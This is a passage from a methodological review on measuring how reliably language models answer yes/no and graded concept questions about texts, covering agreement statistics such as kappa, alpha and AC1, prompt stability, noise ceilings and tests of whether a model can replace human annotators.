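A third reply concerns tests in which a model judges its own examples. In the opening example of the Potemkin study, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that it did not rhyme. The line was bad, but the final verdict, which is the part a feature would store, was right. Mancoridis and Hitzig's prompt asked for examples that were not standard textbook cases, which probably produced more borderline ones. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) adds that a consistent model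 must accept every response it considers valid, but when it generates a response, it must divide its probability among the valid ones. A model that rarely produces a certain kind of slant rhyme therefore does not contradict itself by accepting one. This reply does not cover cases in which the model misjudged a good example, and the published contradiction rates do not show how common those are.

The replies leave the strong conclusion unproven, but defining a concept and applying it are still partly separate abilities in a language model. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, found the same separation in the opposite direction. They gave four open models 100 or 200 labelled examples of an artificial concept, enough to determine the rule behind the labels. The models labelled new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The rules they stated were only 50% to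 63% accurate when applied to the same cases. These rules mislabelled about a third of the cases that the models had labelled correctly, and they typically named nearly all of the seven or eight attributes as relevant, although at most four were.

Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model to state such rules. Its success rate on new concepts rose from 0% to 96%, but its accuracy in labelling cases based on the same examples fell from 64% to 50%, no better than guessing. Training on both tasks together brought both figures to at least 97%.

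### Checking the questions in a set

So a model's correct definition of a concept is no reason to trust its yes/no answers, and its explanation of those answers may not describe the standard it used. Definitions are more useful in the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that models labelled cases much more accurately when given the true rule, and *SCRIBE*'s ratings matched people's better with definitions than without. The Potemkin study's basic classification prompt names the concept without defining it, so adding a definition might prevent some of the errors.

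A few spot checks are not enough either. If a model misclassifies 28% of the texts for a question, it will still classify five randomly chosen texts correctly 19% of the time, and ten 4% of the time. The checks should also include near misses, such as a full rhyme for a question about slant rhyme, because random texts may contain only easy cases.

For a long list of questions, the test on a model's own examples can be a first screen. The answering model writes ten texts that should get a "yes" and ten that should get a "no", then answers the concept question about each, using the exact prompt that will produce the feature. For the 674 questions of Benara and colleagues, this takes about 13,500 yes/no answers, a tiny fraction of the number needed for the embedding itself. When a question produces many contradictions, a person can read the examples to see whether the model wrote them incorrectly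 or misjudged them. A question that passes still needs a test on real texts with human labels.

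## Measuring the reliability of model answers

Repeating a concept question, rewording it and comparing the model's answers with annotators' all produce two or more answers for each text. Psychologists, doctors and content analysts have long summarised such data for human raters, and their statistics apply equally well to a model. But the same statistic can describe very different comparisons, so an agreement of 0.9 means little unless the reader knows which answers were compared.

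| Answers compared | What differs between them | What poor agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the same prompt | Only the random draw | Many borderline texts, or a high temperature |
| Two wordings | The wording and the random draw | A vague question, or wordings that differ in meaning |
| Two option orders, layouts or batches | The surrounding prompt and the random draw | A preference for a position, or influence from other material |
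| Two models | The model and the random draw | Different standards for "yes", or one weak model |
| Two people | The person | A vague concept, difficult texts or careless work |
| A model and people | Who answers | Human divergence, plus noise on both sides |

### Four ways to count agreement

Raw agreement, $a$, is the share of texts that get the same answer twice. It equals one minus the flip rate.

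Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement $e$ that two unrelated sets of answers would reach by chance. If the two sets have base rates $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, then

$$\kappa=\frac{a-e}{1-e},\qquad e=\pi_A\pi_B+(1-\pi_A)(1-\pi_B).$$

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two answers to the same text, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two answers drawn at random from the whole pool. For yes/no answers, a pair counts as 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ. For ratings, researchers usually square the difference, so a 2 and a 3 count as 1 but a 2 and a 6 count as 16. Alpha works with any number of answers per text, even if some are missing, so it is convenient for comparing ten wordings at once. For two complete sets of yes/no answers, it is usually close to kappa.

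The intraclass correlation is another option for ratings. It splits the rating of text $i$ under condition $j$ (a run, a wording or a rater) into parts:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+t_i+c_j+e_{ij}.$$

The term $t_i$ is the text's own level, $c_j$ shifts every rating under condition $j$ equally, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of each part, the two common versions are

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

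With variances of 1.5, 0.3 and 0.5, the agreement version is 0.65 and the consistency version is 0.75. The consistency version suits a linear predictor trained on ratings from a single prompt, while the agreement version suits fixed cut-offs and ratings from several prompts.

### When "yes" is rare

Kappa and raw agreement can give opposite impressions of the same answers. The table shows two questions that a model answered twice for each of 1,000 texts. For each question, the model changed 40 answers, 20 in each direction. The AC1 row shows a third statistic, defined by the Gwet formula below.

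| | Rare concept | Common concept |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in both runs | 30 | 480 |
| "No" in both runs | 930 | 480 |
| Different answers | 40 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1s from one run that are 1s in the other | 60% | 96% |

For the rare concept, the model answers "yes" for 50 texts (5%) in each run, so two runs with unrelated answers would agree on $0.05^2+0.95^2=90.5\%$ of texts by chance. The model's 96% agreement is only 58% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two in five of the "yes" answers would become "no" in a second run.

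Some statisticians consider such low kappas a defect. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. Raw agreement on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues call this a paradox and recommend always using AC1, which was 0.88. Their counts, however, suggest that the low kappa was informative, because the evaluators agreed that most trials had randomised individuals but hardly agreed on which ones were the exceptions. One evaluator found no community trials, another found four and the third found six, and the agreement figures imply that the last two agreed on only one of these.

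AC1, proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance:

$$\text{AC1}=\frac{a-\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=2\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the average of the two base rates. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, explain the reasoning. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and toss a fair coin for the others. Nobody knows the share of coin tosses, so Gwet approximates it by $4\pi(1-\pi)$, and half of those items agree by luck.

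The assumption suits a language model fairly well, since its answers vary mostly on borderline texts. The approximation is harder to defend, because the formula treats every answer as a coin toss when a question has a base rate of 50%, even if none of the texts are borderline. Vach and Gerke also note that $\gamma$ is the probability that two unrelated raters would *disagree*, so AC1 rises as a concept becomes rarer. In one of their examples, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of the items and disagree on 20%, the most possible at that rate, yet AC1 is 0.76 while kappa is −0.11. Two programs that each said "yes" to a random 5% of texts without reading them would have an expected AC1 of about 0.9 and a kappa of 0.

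An experiment with known answers favours raw agreement over kappa and alpha as a measure of reliability. For *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers grouped their answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired judgements. Because they knew the true lengths, the researchers could estimate how much agreement came from lucky guesses, and they subtracted this from raw agreement to get true reliability. Raw agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability across sessions, AC1 explained 72%, and kappa and alpha explained 31% each. In sessions where one answer was correct 99% of the time, true reliability averaged 0.56 and kappa averaged 0.04.

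This result is partly due to how the standard is defined. The standard is raw agreement minus a deduction, so it tends to follow raw agreement, and it gives the same credit for agreeing on the common answer as on the rare one. The raters also guessed between two bars, much like the coin tosses that Gwet assumes. Still, the experiment shows that kappa is a poor estimate of how often raters know the answer.

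Much of the dispute is therefore about what people want to measure. Raw agreement shows what share of stored values would stay the same in another run. Kappa is more useful for judging whether a feature distinguishes texts, because a linear predictor depends on variation between texts, and kappa equals the correlation between two runs' columns of 0s and 1s when the runs have the same base rate. For features, kappa or alpha should therefore be the main coefficient, reported alongside raw agreement.

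AC1 helps when "yes" is so rare that kappa depends on one or two texts. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* (2026) reports the reliability of each item on a form for classifying people's accounts of recovery. For the item on whether the narrator had difficulty seeing, repeated ratings by the same person matched 98.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.00. For several other items, kappa could not be calculated because every answer was the same, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. When "yes" is this rare, a high AC1 confirms that the answers rarely change, but showing that the model recognises the concept requires more positive examples.

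AC1 can also help in comparing agreement between groups with different base rates, because it is less sensitive to the base rate than kappa. Between the two columns of the table above, AC1 changes by 0.04 and kappa by 0.34. *The effects of delayed auditory feedback* (2026) uses AC1 because the researchers expected speech errors to be more common in some experimental conditions than in others.

Reporting four counts (both yes, both no, and the two kinds of disagreement) lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. Verbal labels are less useful. The best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary, and Vach and Gerke warn against applying them to AC1, which tends to be higher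 than kappa. A fixed threshold is also much stricter for rare concepts. At an alpha of 0.8, two runs disagree on 10% of the texts if the base rate is 50%, but on only 1.9% if it is 5%.

### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, use Krippendorff's alpha to score prompt stability automatically, without human labels. They treat each run or wording as a separate rater. One version of the score compares repeated runs of the same prompt, and the other compares the original prompt with machine-generated paraphrases.

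The researchers tested six datasets with two tasks each, mainly using GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1. For the first version, they ran each prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts. Additional runs make the estimate of alpha more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. For the second, a separate program, PEGASUS, wrote ten paraphrases at each of 25 temperature settings between 0.1 and 5.0. Low settings gave close rewordings, while high settings gave prompts that drifted in meaning or became incoherent. The reply-format instruction stayed the same. The experiment produced 3,144,022 annotations in total.

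With repetition, agreement quickly settled at a high level on most tasks. The clearest exception was guessing whether a voter chose Biden or Trump from a profile that omitted the voter's party and ideology. Scores also took longer to settle for rating the tone of short news articles and for detecting populist language in senators' tweets. Placing British party manifestos on a ten-point left-right scale was among the most stable tasks.

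Rewording caused far more trouble. For seven of the twelve tasks, alpha soon fell below 0.8 or swung widely even though the paraphrases were still close to the original:

- the tone of news articles, both in the full set and in the short articles
- the stance of tweets towards Donald Trump, both with and without a "none" option
- the most important issue named in a survey response, with either six or twelve issues to choose from
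- the vote of a person whose profile lacked political information

This list does not include identifying populist language, the task most like a concept question. It also does not include identifying a senator's party, the two manifesto tasks, or predicting votes from full profiles.

These failures had different causes. When Barrie and colleagues discarded replies that were not in the required format, the scores for the survey responses rose sharply, so the model had mostly been breaking the format rather than changing its answer. The same filter barely raised the scores for the incomplete voter profiles, which do not contain enough information. GPT-4o-mini gave more stable answers on the worst tasks but had the same difficulty with those profiles. The prompts may also have contributed. The one for news articles asked for a label of "positive or negative" but then offered "neutral" as a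 third answer, and each paraphrase could resolve this contradiction differently.

The score works best as an early warning. The whole experiment cost about $158, but a random 2% of the data, at about $3, reproduced the main trends for most datasets. Researchers should read the paraphrases and use only those that keep the meaning, because an average over all 25 settings includes garbled prompts. They can also compare the wordings in pairs to see whether one bad paraphrase is responsible for a low alpha. Alpha also depends on the base rate, so a rare concept can score lower than a common one even if the model changes the same number of answers.

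### The human noise ceiling

People's ratings also contain noise, so even a model that always gave the right answer could not agree with them perfectly. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation such a model could be expected to reach.

Suppose that the average rating of a text, $H$, consists of a true value $T$ and an unrelated error $E$. The reliability of the averaged ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the true values:

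$$R_H=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}.$$

If a perfect model returns $T$, its correlation with the human average is

$$\operatorname{corr}(T,H)=\sqrt{R_H}.$$

To find $R_H$, a researcher can start from the intraclass correlation $r$ of a single rater. If $k$ people rate each text and their errors are independent, the reliability of their average is

$$R_H=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

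With $r=0.4$ and five raters, $R_H$ is 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.88. A model that correlates with the raters' average at 0.70 reaches 80% of that ceiling. Judging the correlation of 0.767 in *SCRIBE* requires a similar ceiling for its human ratings. That ceiling must be calculated in the same way as the correlation, which *SCRIBE* computed for each word across the 65 properties.

The model's own noise lowers the correlation further. If $R_M$ is the reliability of the model's ratings and the errors on both sides are unrelated, then

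$$r_{MH}=\rho\,\sqrt{R_M R_H},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation that would remain without noise. Averaging several model answers can raise $R_M$, but it has no effect on $\rho$.

Yes/no labels also have a ceiling. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 94% of the time, so a perfect model would match only 94% of the majority labels. In practice, annotators' errors are rarely independent. If all three overlook the same vague references to time, their ratings look more reliable than they are, and the calculated ceiling is too high. A model that makes the same mistakes can exceed the correct ceiling.

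### When a model can stand in for an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a model agrees with a group of annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other, instead of setting a fixed accuracy target. The test can run with two annotators, but the researchers recommend at least three for more reliable results. Labels for 50 to 100 texts are usually enough.

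The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time. For each text, it counts how many of the remaining annotators gave the same answer as the model, and how many gave the same answer as the person left out. Whichever count is higher wins the text, and a tie counts as a success for both. Let $\rho^f$ be the model's share of successes and $\rho^h$ the person's. The model beats that annotator if a statistical test supports

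$$\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is than the human annotators. The researchers suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla label 100 sentences. Anna is left out first, and her labels and the model's are compared with Ben's and Carla's. The model agrees with them better than Anna does on 12 sentences, Anna agrees better on 8, and the other 80 are ties. The model therefore does at least as well as Anna on 92 sentences ($\rho^f=0.92$), and Anna does at least as well as the model on 88 ($\rho^h=0.88$). With an allowance of 0.1, the difference of 0.04 is 3.1 standard errors above the threshold of $-0.1$, so the model beats Anna. The comparison is then repeated for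 Ben and for Carla.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. In the task closest to concept questions, the models answered yes/no questions about how climate articles frame their subject. Five of the six models passed, and GPT-4o beat all four annotators, although it matched the majority label only 80% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash also beat all four, matching the majority label 69% of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. A model can therefore pass even if many of the stored values differ from the majority label.

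Results also varied between questions within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed the questions about colour but did poorly on those about asymmetry and irregular borders, so a pass for a whole question set does not justify using every question in it.

The basic version of the test can pass a model that fails to detect a rare concept. Calderon and colleagues found that Mistral-7B passed on the factual consistency of summaries because it gave the top score about as often as the experts, who did so 89% of the time. The problem can be worse for yes/no questions. Suppose three annotators agree perfectly and say "yes" to the same five of 100 texts. A program that always answers "no" loses to each annotator on those five texts and ties on the other 95, so $\rho^h-\rho^f$ is only 0.05. With an allowance of 0.1, the program counts as beating all three annotators and passes.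 The researchers offer a correction that gives rare labels more weight, and tests of concept questions with few positives should use it.

A successor from November 2026 largely avoids this problem. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, repeatedly draw a random sample of texts with three human labels each, replace one label per text with the model's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the data support the conclusion that

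$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}}>\alpha_{\text{human}}-0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}}).$$

In the example with five positive texts, replacing one annotator with the program that always outputs "no" would lower alpha from 1 to 0.48, a drop far too large for the program to pass the new test. The test also works when different people labelled different texts, which is common in crowdsourced data.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61. One dataset had independently known answers. On that dataset, nine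 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is least informative when the human annotators disagree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, because replacing one set of near-random labels with another changes little. The researchers recommend using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2. Even then, a pass means the model can acceptably replace one of the annotators, who may be poor judges of the concept.

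### Why reliable answers can still be wrong

High reliability shows that something stable determines the answers, but not what that is. Suppose a model rates how formal texts are, and three unrelated influences account for the variance in its ratings: actual formality (30%), text length (60%) and random variation (10%). A text's formality and length are the same every time the model reads it, so repeated ratings correlate at $0.30+0.60=0.90$. Their correlation with formality is only $\sqrt{0.30}=0.55$. Averaging many runs removes the random variation and brings reliability close to 1, but the correlation with formality rises only to $\sqrt{0.30/0.90}=0.58$.

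Reliability sets only an upper limit on validity. A measure with a reliability of $R$ cannot correlate with its concept at more than $\sqrt{R}$, and it may not correlate with it at all. A researcher can therefore reject a question because its reliability is low, but needs other evidence to accept one whose reliability is high.

Agreement between different wordings or models is somewhat stronger evidence than agreement between runs, since it rules out quirks of a single prompt or model. Answers can still agree for the wrong reason if they all rely on the same shortcut, such as treating long texts as formal. Human labels can have the same flaw, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models limits every test that relies on annotators. The best safeguard is to include texts for which the concept and the likely shortcut give different labels, such as short formal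 notices and long casual messages, and to label them using a written definition.

### What to report for each question

An average over a question set can hide the questions that fail. If 600 of 674 questions have a kappa of 0.9 and the other 74 have a kappa of 0.2, the average is still 0.82. The Norwegian form shows a better way, with a separate row of results for every item. A minimal report on a set of concept questions needs the following for each one:

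1. The exact wording, any definition or examples, and the rest of the prompt, with the model version and settings.
2. The number of texts tested, how the researcher chose them, and how many replies contained no valid answer.
3. The base rate under each condition.
4. The four counts, raw agreement and kappa for a repeated run, for at least one rewording and for the reversed order of the options.
5. The same figures for the model against the majority of at least three people, along with the agreement among those people.
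6. A confidence interval for each coefficient.

The example below gives invented numbers for the question "Does the sentence mention time?". The first three rows use 1,000 sentences and the last uses 300. "First" and "second" refer to the two sides in the order listed.

| Comparison | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, repeated run | 112 | 6 | 8 | 874 | 98.6% | 0.93 |
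| "Mention", "reference" | 90 | 28 | 12 | 870 | 96.0% | 0.80 |
| "Yes or no", "no or yes" | 105 | 13 | 5 | 877 | 98.2% | 0.91 |
| Model, majority of three people | 27 | 9 | 6 | 258 | 95.0% | 0.75 |

The second row shows that "reference" is the stricter wording, since it removes 28 of the original 1s and adds only 12. In the last row, a quarter of the model's 1s lack the support of most annotators, even though raw agreement is 95%.

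The number of positive examples matters more than the total number of texts. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, recommends at least 20 to 30 texts per category. At a base rate of 5%, finding 25 positives takes about 500 randomly chosen texts. Even then the estimate is rough. For the rare concept in the earlier table, a kappa of 0.58 from 1,000 texts has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.70. With 200 texts, the interval would be about 0.3 to 0.8. A researcher can calculate such an interval by repeatedly resampling whole texts, each with all its answers. The software for the Prompt Stability Score resamples single answers instead, which ignores the link between answers to the same text and probably makes the intervals too narrow.

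Adding likely positives saves labelling work, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises aiming for a balanced set of labels. But a balanced sample changes kappa, as the difference between 0.58 and 0.92 shows. Researchers should therefore weight the texts back to their original proportions before calculating coefficients for the whole collection.

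The *Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* also recommends setting a target for agreement in advance, based on the planned use and on how well people agree. In its running example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise reached agreement above 0.85 on how specific students' goals were, so it was reasonable to expect a similar result from a model. Törnberg adds that the final check must use labels that were not used to improve the prompt. Otherwise the prompt may fit the quirks of those texts, which would make the reported agreement too high.

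The checks that don't need human labels are feasible even for a long list of questions. Four sets of answers on 1,000 texts for each of Benara and colleagues' 674 questions come to 2.7 million answers, less than 3% of the number used for the full embedding. Human labelling is the bottleneck, since three people labelling 300 texts per question would need to produce about 26,000 labels for the 29-question version and more than 600,000 for the full list. For the longer list, a researcher can label the questions with the largest weights in the predictor, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many of the unchecked questions would fail.

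## How often model answers differ from human answers

On the yes/no questions researchers have tested most closely, recent models disagree with a careful person about as often as two careful people disagree with each other. The rate depends heavily on the question and the texts, and the gap between models and people is wider on graded ratings.

### People and models rating the same words

*SCRIBE* asked 921 people and its four open models to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly a word is associated with a property, such as "bus" with visible movement. The questions covered 323 word-property pairs. Some participants saw the word alone, and others saw it in a sentence written to weaken the association ("The bus was parked at the station") or to strengthen it ("The bus sped down the highway"). Nobody rated the same pair in more than one condition, and each pair received about 12 ratings per condition.

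| | Weakening sentence | No sentence | Strengthening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, people | 2.67 | 3.23 | 4.23 |
| Average rating, models | 1.58 | 2.18 | 3.54 |
| Reliability of one person's rating | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Reliability of an average of eight people | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of models with that average | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| The same, as a share of the noise ceiling | 81% | 80% | 75% |

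Single ratings were so noisy that even a perfect model would correlate with one participant at only about 0.49 to 0.63. A researcher who compares any model with one annotator will therefore see a lot of disagreement. Averages of eight people's ratings are much less noisy, and the models' combined ratings reached 75% to 81% of the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect model could have with those averages. Squaring these percentages gives the share of variance in people's underlying ratings that the models account for, 56% to 66%.

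Older human ratings of the same words, from the study that supplied the properties, also fell short of the ceiling. They reached 84% of it without a sentence, only slightly more than the models' 80%. The researchers calculated that matching the models' agreement with the human average would take 2.6 people without a sentence, 4.1 with a strengthening sentence and 5.1 with a weakening one. It took more people with a sentence because individual people's ratings became noisier, even though the models' correlations were also lower.

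Context shifted people's and models' answers in the same direction. The average was higher with the strengthening sentences than with the weakening ones, by 1.56 points for people and 1.96 for the models. One of the four models had written the sentences, but the effect was just as strong when that model was excluded. However, sentences written to strengthen or weaken a single property are an easy case, and the researchers have not yet compared the models with people on natural text.

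The models also rated properties lower than people did, by about one point in two of the conditions and by 0.7 with strengthening sentences. The mean squared error separates this offset from other kinds of disagreement:

$$\text{MSE}=(\bar y-\bar h)^2+(s_y-s_h)^2+2\,s_y s_h(1-r).$$

Here $\bar y$ and $\bar h$ are the average ratings from models and people, $s_y$ and $s_h$ are their standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation. Without a sentence, the error of 2.59 consists of 1.09 from the offset, 0.07 from the difference in spread and 1.43 from imperfect correlation. Noise in the human averages accounts for 0.36 of the total.

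For words shown alone, the gap was widest for medium pairs, which people rated 3.43 on average and the models rated 2.08. The averages were 1.78 and 0.69 for weakly associated pairs, and 4.47 and 3.76 for strong ones. Careless participants could explain part of the gap for weak pairs, because random answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale, but they can't explain the gap for strong pairs, where random answers would have lowered the human average. If a researcher converted the ratings to yes or no with a cut-off at 3, a typical medium pair would be a yes for people and a no for the models.

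### Yes/no questions about texts

In 2024, Benara and colleagues ran an early test of yes/no answers on 54 sets of labelled texts. The questions resemble those used in an embedding, such as whether a text contains irony, involves crime or asks for a quantity. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models all had fairly high average accuracy, with GPT-4 slightly ahead. The researchers consider this test harder than labelling ten-word fragments of stories because the texts averaged more than 50 words and some exceeded 1,000.

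Accuracy was lowest on the question "Is the input about math research?", where it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models answered "yes" for most of the negative examples (texts for which the correct answer was "no"), which came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and usually contained numbers, mathematical notation and statistics. The same models would probably have done well if the negative examples had been football reports. Accuracy on a concept question is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the negative examples.

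*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* repeated this kind of test with newer models. It took one yes/no concept from each of 14 published political science studies, with 100 randomly chosen texts per concept. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and three doctoral students applied the same written instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The study's 165 paid online workers agreed with the students much less often.

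Models disagreed with students mostly on texts where the students disagreed with each other. This is partly inevitable, since any answer to such a text contradicts at least one student. The researchers therefore also measured agreement with a student whose answer was not used to decide which texts were ambiguous. In the studies with more reliable human coding, that agreement was 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

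Some features of the design may have helped the models. The three students were the study's authors, and GPT-5.5 helped draft the instructions from the published articles. However, repeating the test with the original, more detailed instructions from three studies confirmed the main findings. Random samples of 100 texts also contain few positive examples of any rare concept.

*RouterInterp* (2026), a study of how language models route text through their specialised parts, found a similar result in a smaller blind test. Two people and a model labelled the same examples yes or no. The two people agreed 81% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, while a person and the model agreed 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. The difference was not statistically significant. If independent noise alone explained the disagreement between the two people, an error-free labeller would reach a kappa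 of about $\sqrt{0.49}=0.70$ with either of them, so the model would have room to improve even if the difference were real.

Other recent results are less favourable, since models failed most of Omar and colleagues' replacement tests.

Combining many questions into one figure can also make agreement look better than it is. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that agreement among its annotators was higher when calculated over all the rated qualities together than when calculated for each quality and then averaged, and it recommends judging models on each quality separately. For example, suppose a model and a person give unrelated answers to two yes/no questions about a set of texts, and each answers "yes" 5% of the time to the first question and 95% of the time to the second. They agree on 90.5% of the texts by chance, so kappa is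 0 for each question. In the combined data, half the answers are "yes", so chance agreement appears to be 50% and kappa rises to 0.81.

*SCRIBE*'s human study reduces this problem by including two weakly, two moderately and two strongly associated words for each property. Six words are still too few to show whether the models handle any one property well.

### Human checks of concepts used in predictors

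In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer questions about texts for a concept bottleneck model. Each question came with a description of the concept, a list of permitted answers and criteria for choosing among them. Crowd workers answered the same questions for two collections of texts. On restaurant reviews, GPT-4's answers for the median concept had a correlation of 0.81 with the workers' answers and matched them exactly for 89% of the texts. On news articles that might be fake, the figures were 0.32 and 55%.

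Most of the shortfall on news came from concepts that are hard to measure. For "Fact Checking", GPT-4 answered that articles could be fact-checked although it had no access to outside sources. The scoring may also have exaggerated the disagreement. In the researchers' example concept, "uncertain" and "not applicable" both become 0, so a worker and a model could choose different answers and still produce the same feature value. When the workers had no clear majority, the researchers recorded "uncertain", and a model that gave a definite answer counted as wrong.

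*CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-T5, an open model that can run on a hospital's own computers. A radiologist wrote 105 yes/no questions about chest x-ray reports, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", and labelled 50 reports. The model's probabilities of "yes" separated reports with a finding from reports without it much better than they separated other hospital notes by official diagnosis code. The researchers suggest that errors in the codes may explain the difference, but the notes and questions also differed. They could not measure this separation for findings that never occurred in the 50 reports.

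In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 people rated how far they agreed with a model's summaries of concepts, and 21 people did the same for passages the model had highlighted as examples. The researchers report close alignment, but agreeing with an answer already on the screen is easier than reaching it independently, and people's tendency to acquiesce may have raised the ratings. In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) screen concepts by how well annotators agree on them. This can remove vague questions, but not questions that all the annotators misread in the same way.

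### Why a model and a person disagree

A disagreement may mean that the model is wrong, that the human label is wrong, or that the text and the question allow both answers. It helps to first repeat the question and set aside texts on which the model's answer changes. Four causes explain many of the remaining disagreements.

| Cause | Typical pattern | A check that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
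| A different boundary for a vague concept | Near misses, mostly in one direction | Add a definition, then ask both the model and people again |
| Missing knowledge | Specialist terms, or facts that the text does not contain | Explain the term or supply the facts |
| A different use of the scale | Similar rankings, but higher or lower ratings | Compare the averages, and adjust the ratings with a straight line |
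| Errors in the human labels | Labels that change when people answer again | Have people relabel the texts without seeing the earlier answers |

In the question about mathematics, the models applied the phrase "about math research" more broadly than the labels. The phrase doesn't clearly exclude a chemistry paper full of equations. A general bias toward "yes" could produce the same errors, but it would also produce a "yes" for many film reviews.

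In *Observational Equivalence*, clarifying vague instructions raised agreement both among people and between people and the stronger models, so the instructions had caused some of the disagreement. If a definition had helped only the models, the likely explanation would be that people already shared a convention that the prompt left out. Researchers can also create a difference in where the boundary falls by setting a low threshold for "yes", as Oda and colleagues did.

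A model may not know the terms used in specialist questions. McInerney and colleagues' list includes the "shmoo sign", an outline of the heart named after a cartoon character. A model that has not learned the term can only guess, but it might answer correctly if the question described the outline in plain words. Crowd workers would have the same difficulty, so specialists need to label such questions.

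Explaining the term would not have helped with "Fact Checking", because the evidence lies outside the article. The researcher has to supply that evidence or ask a question that a reader could answer from the article alone. McInerney and colleagues similarly distinguish asking whether a patient is at risk of death, which requires a prediction, from asking about an enlarged heart, which a reader can look up in the record.

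The one-point offset in *SCRIBE* is a difference in how the scale is used. The published figures imply that the best straight-line adjustment would reduce the squared error for words shown without a sentence from 2.59 to about 1.1. A researcher should fit the line on some of the pairs and test it on others. The same line probably won't work in every context, since the offset was smaller with strengthening sentences. When ratings are converted to yes or no, the offset looks the same as a stricter boundary, so the graded ratings are needed to distinguish the two.

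McInerney and colleagues also describe an error in a reference label. An automatic labelling program had marked a report as negative for edema, a build-up of fluid, but their predictor classified it as positive. The radiologist reviewed the report and agreed with the predictor. People make such errors too. In the drug-discovery study, annotators who were asked the same question twice, knowingly or not, gave the same answer only 82% of the time on average.

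Reviewing only the texts where the model and the human label disagree biases measured agreement upward. Each disputed yes/no label either stays the same or changes to the model's answer, so agreement can rise but not fall. A fair review also includes texts where the model and the label agree, and hides from the reviewer which answer came from the model.

### When people give different answers

People still disagree about some texts after a researcher has clarified the question and corrected the labels. *ACORN* (2024), which compares human and model ratings of explanations for commonsense reasoning, points out that such disagreement can reflect real differences of opinion rather than noise. When it does, a single correct label leaves out some of those opinions.

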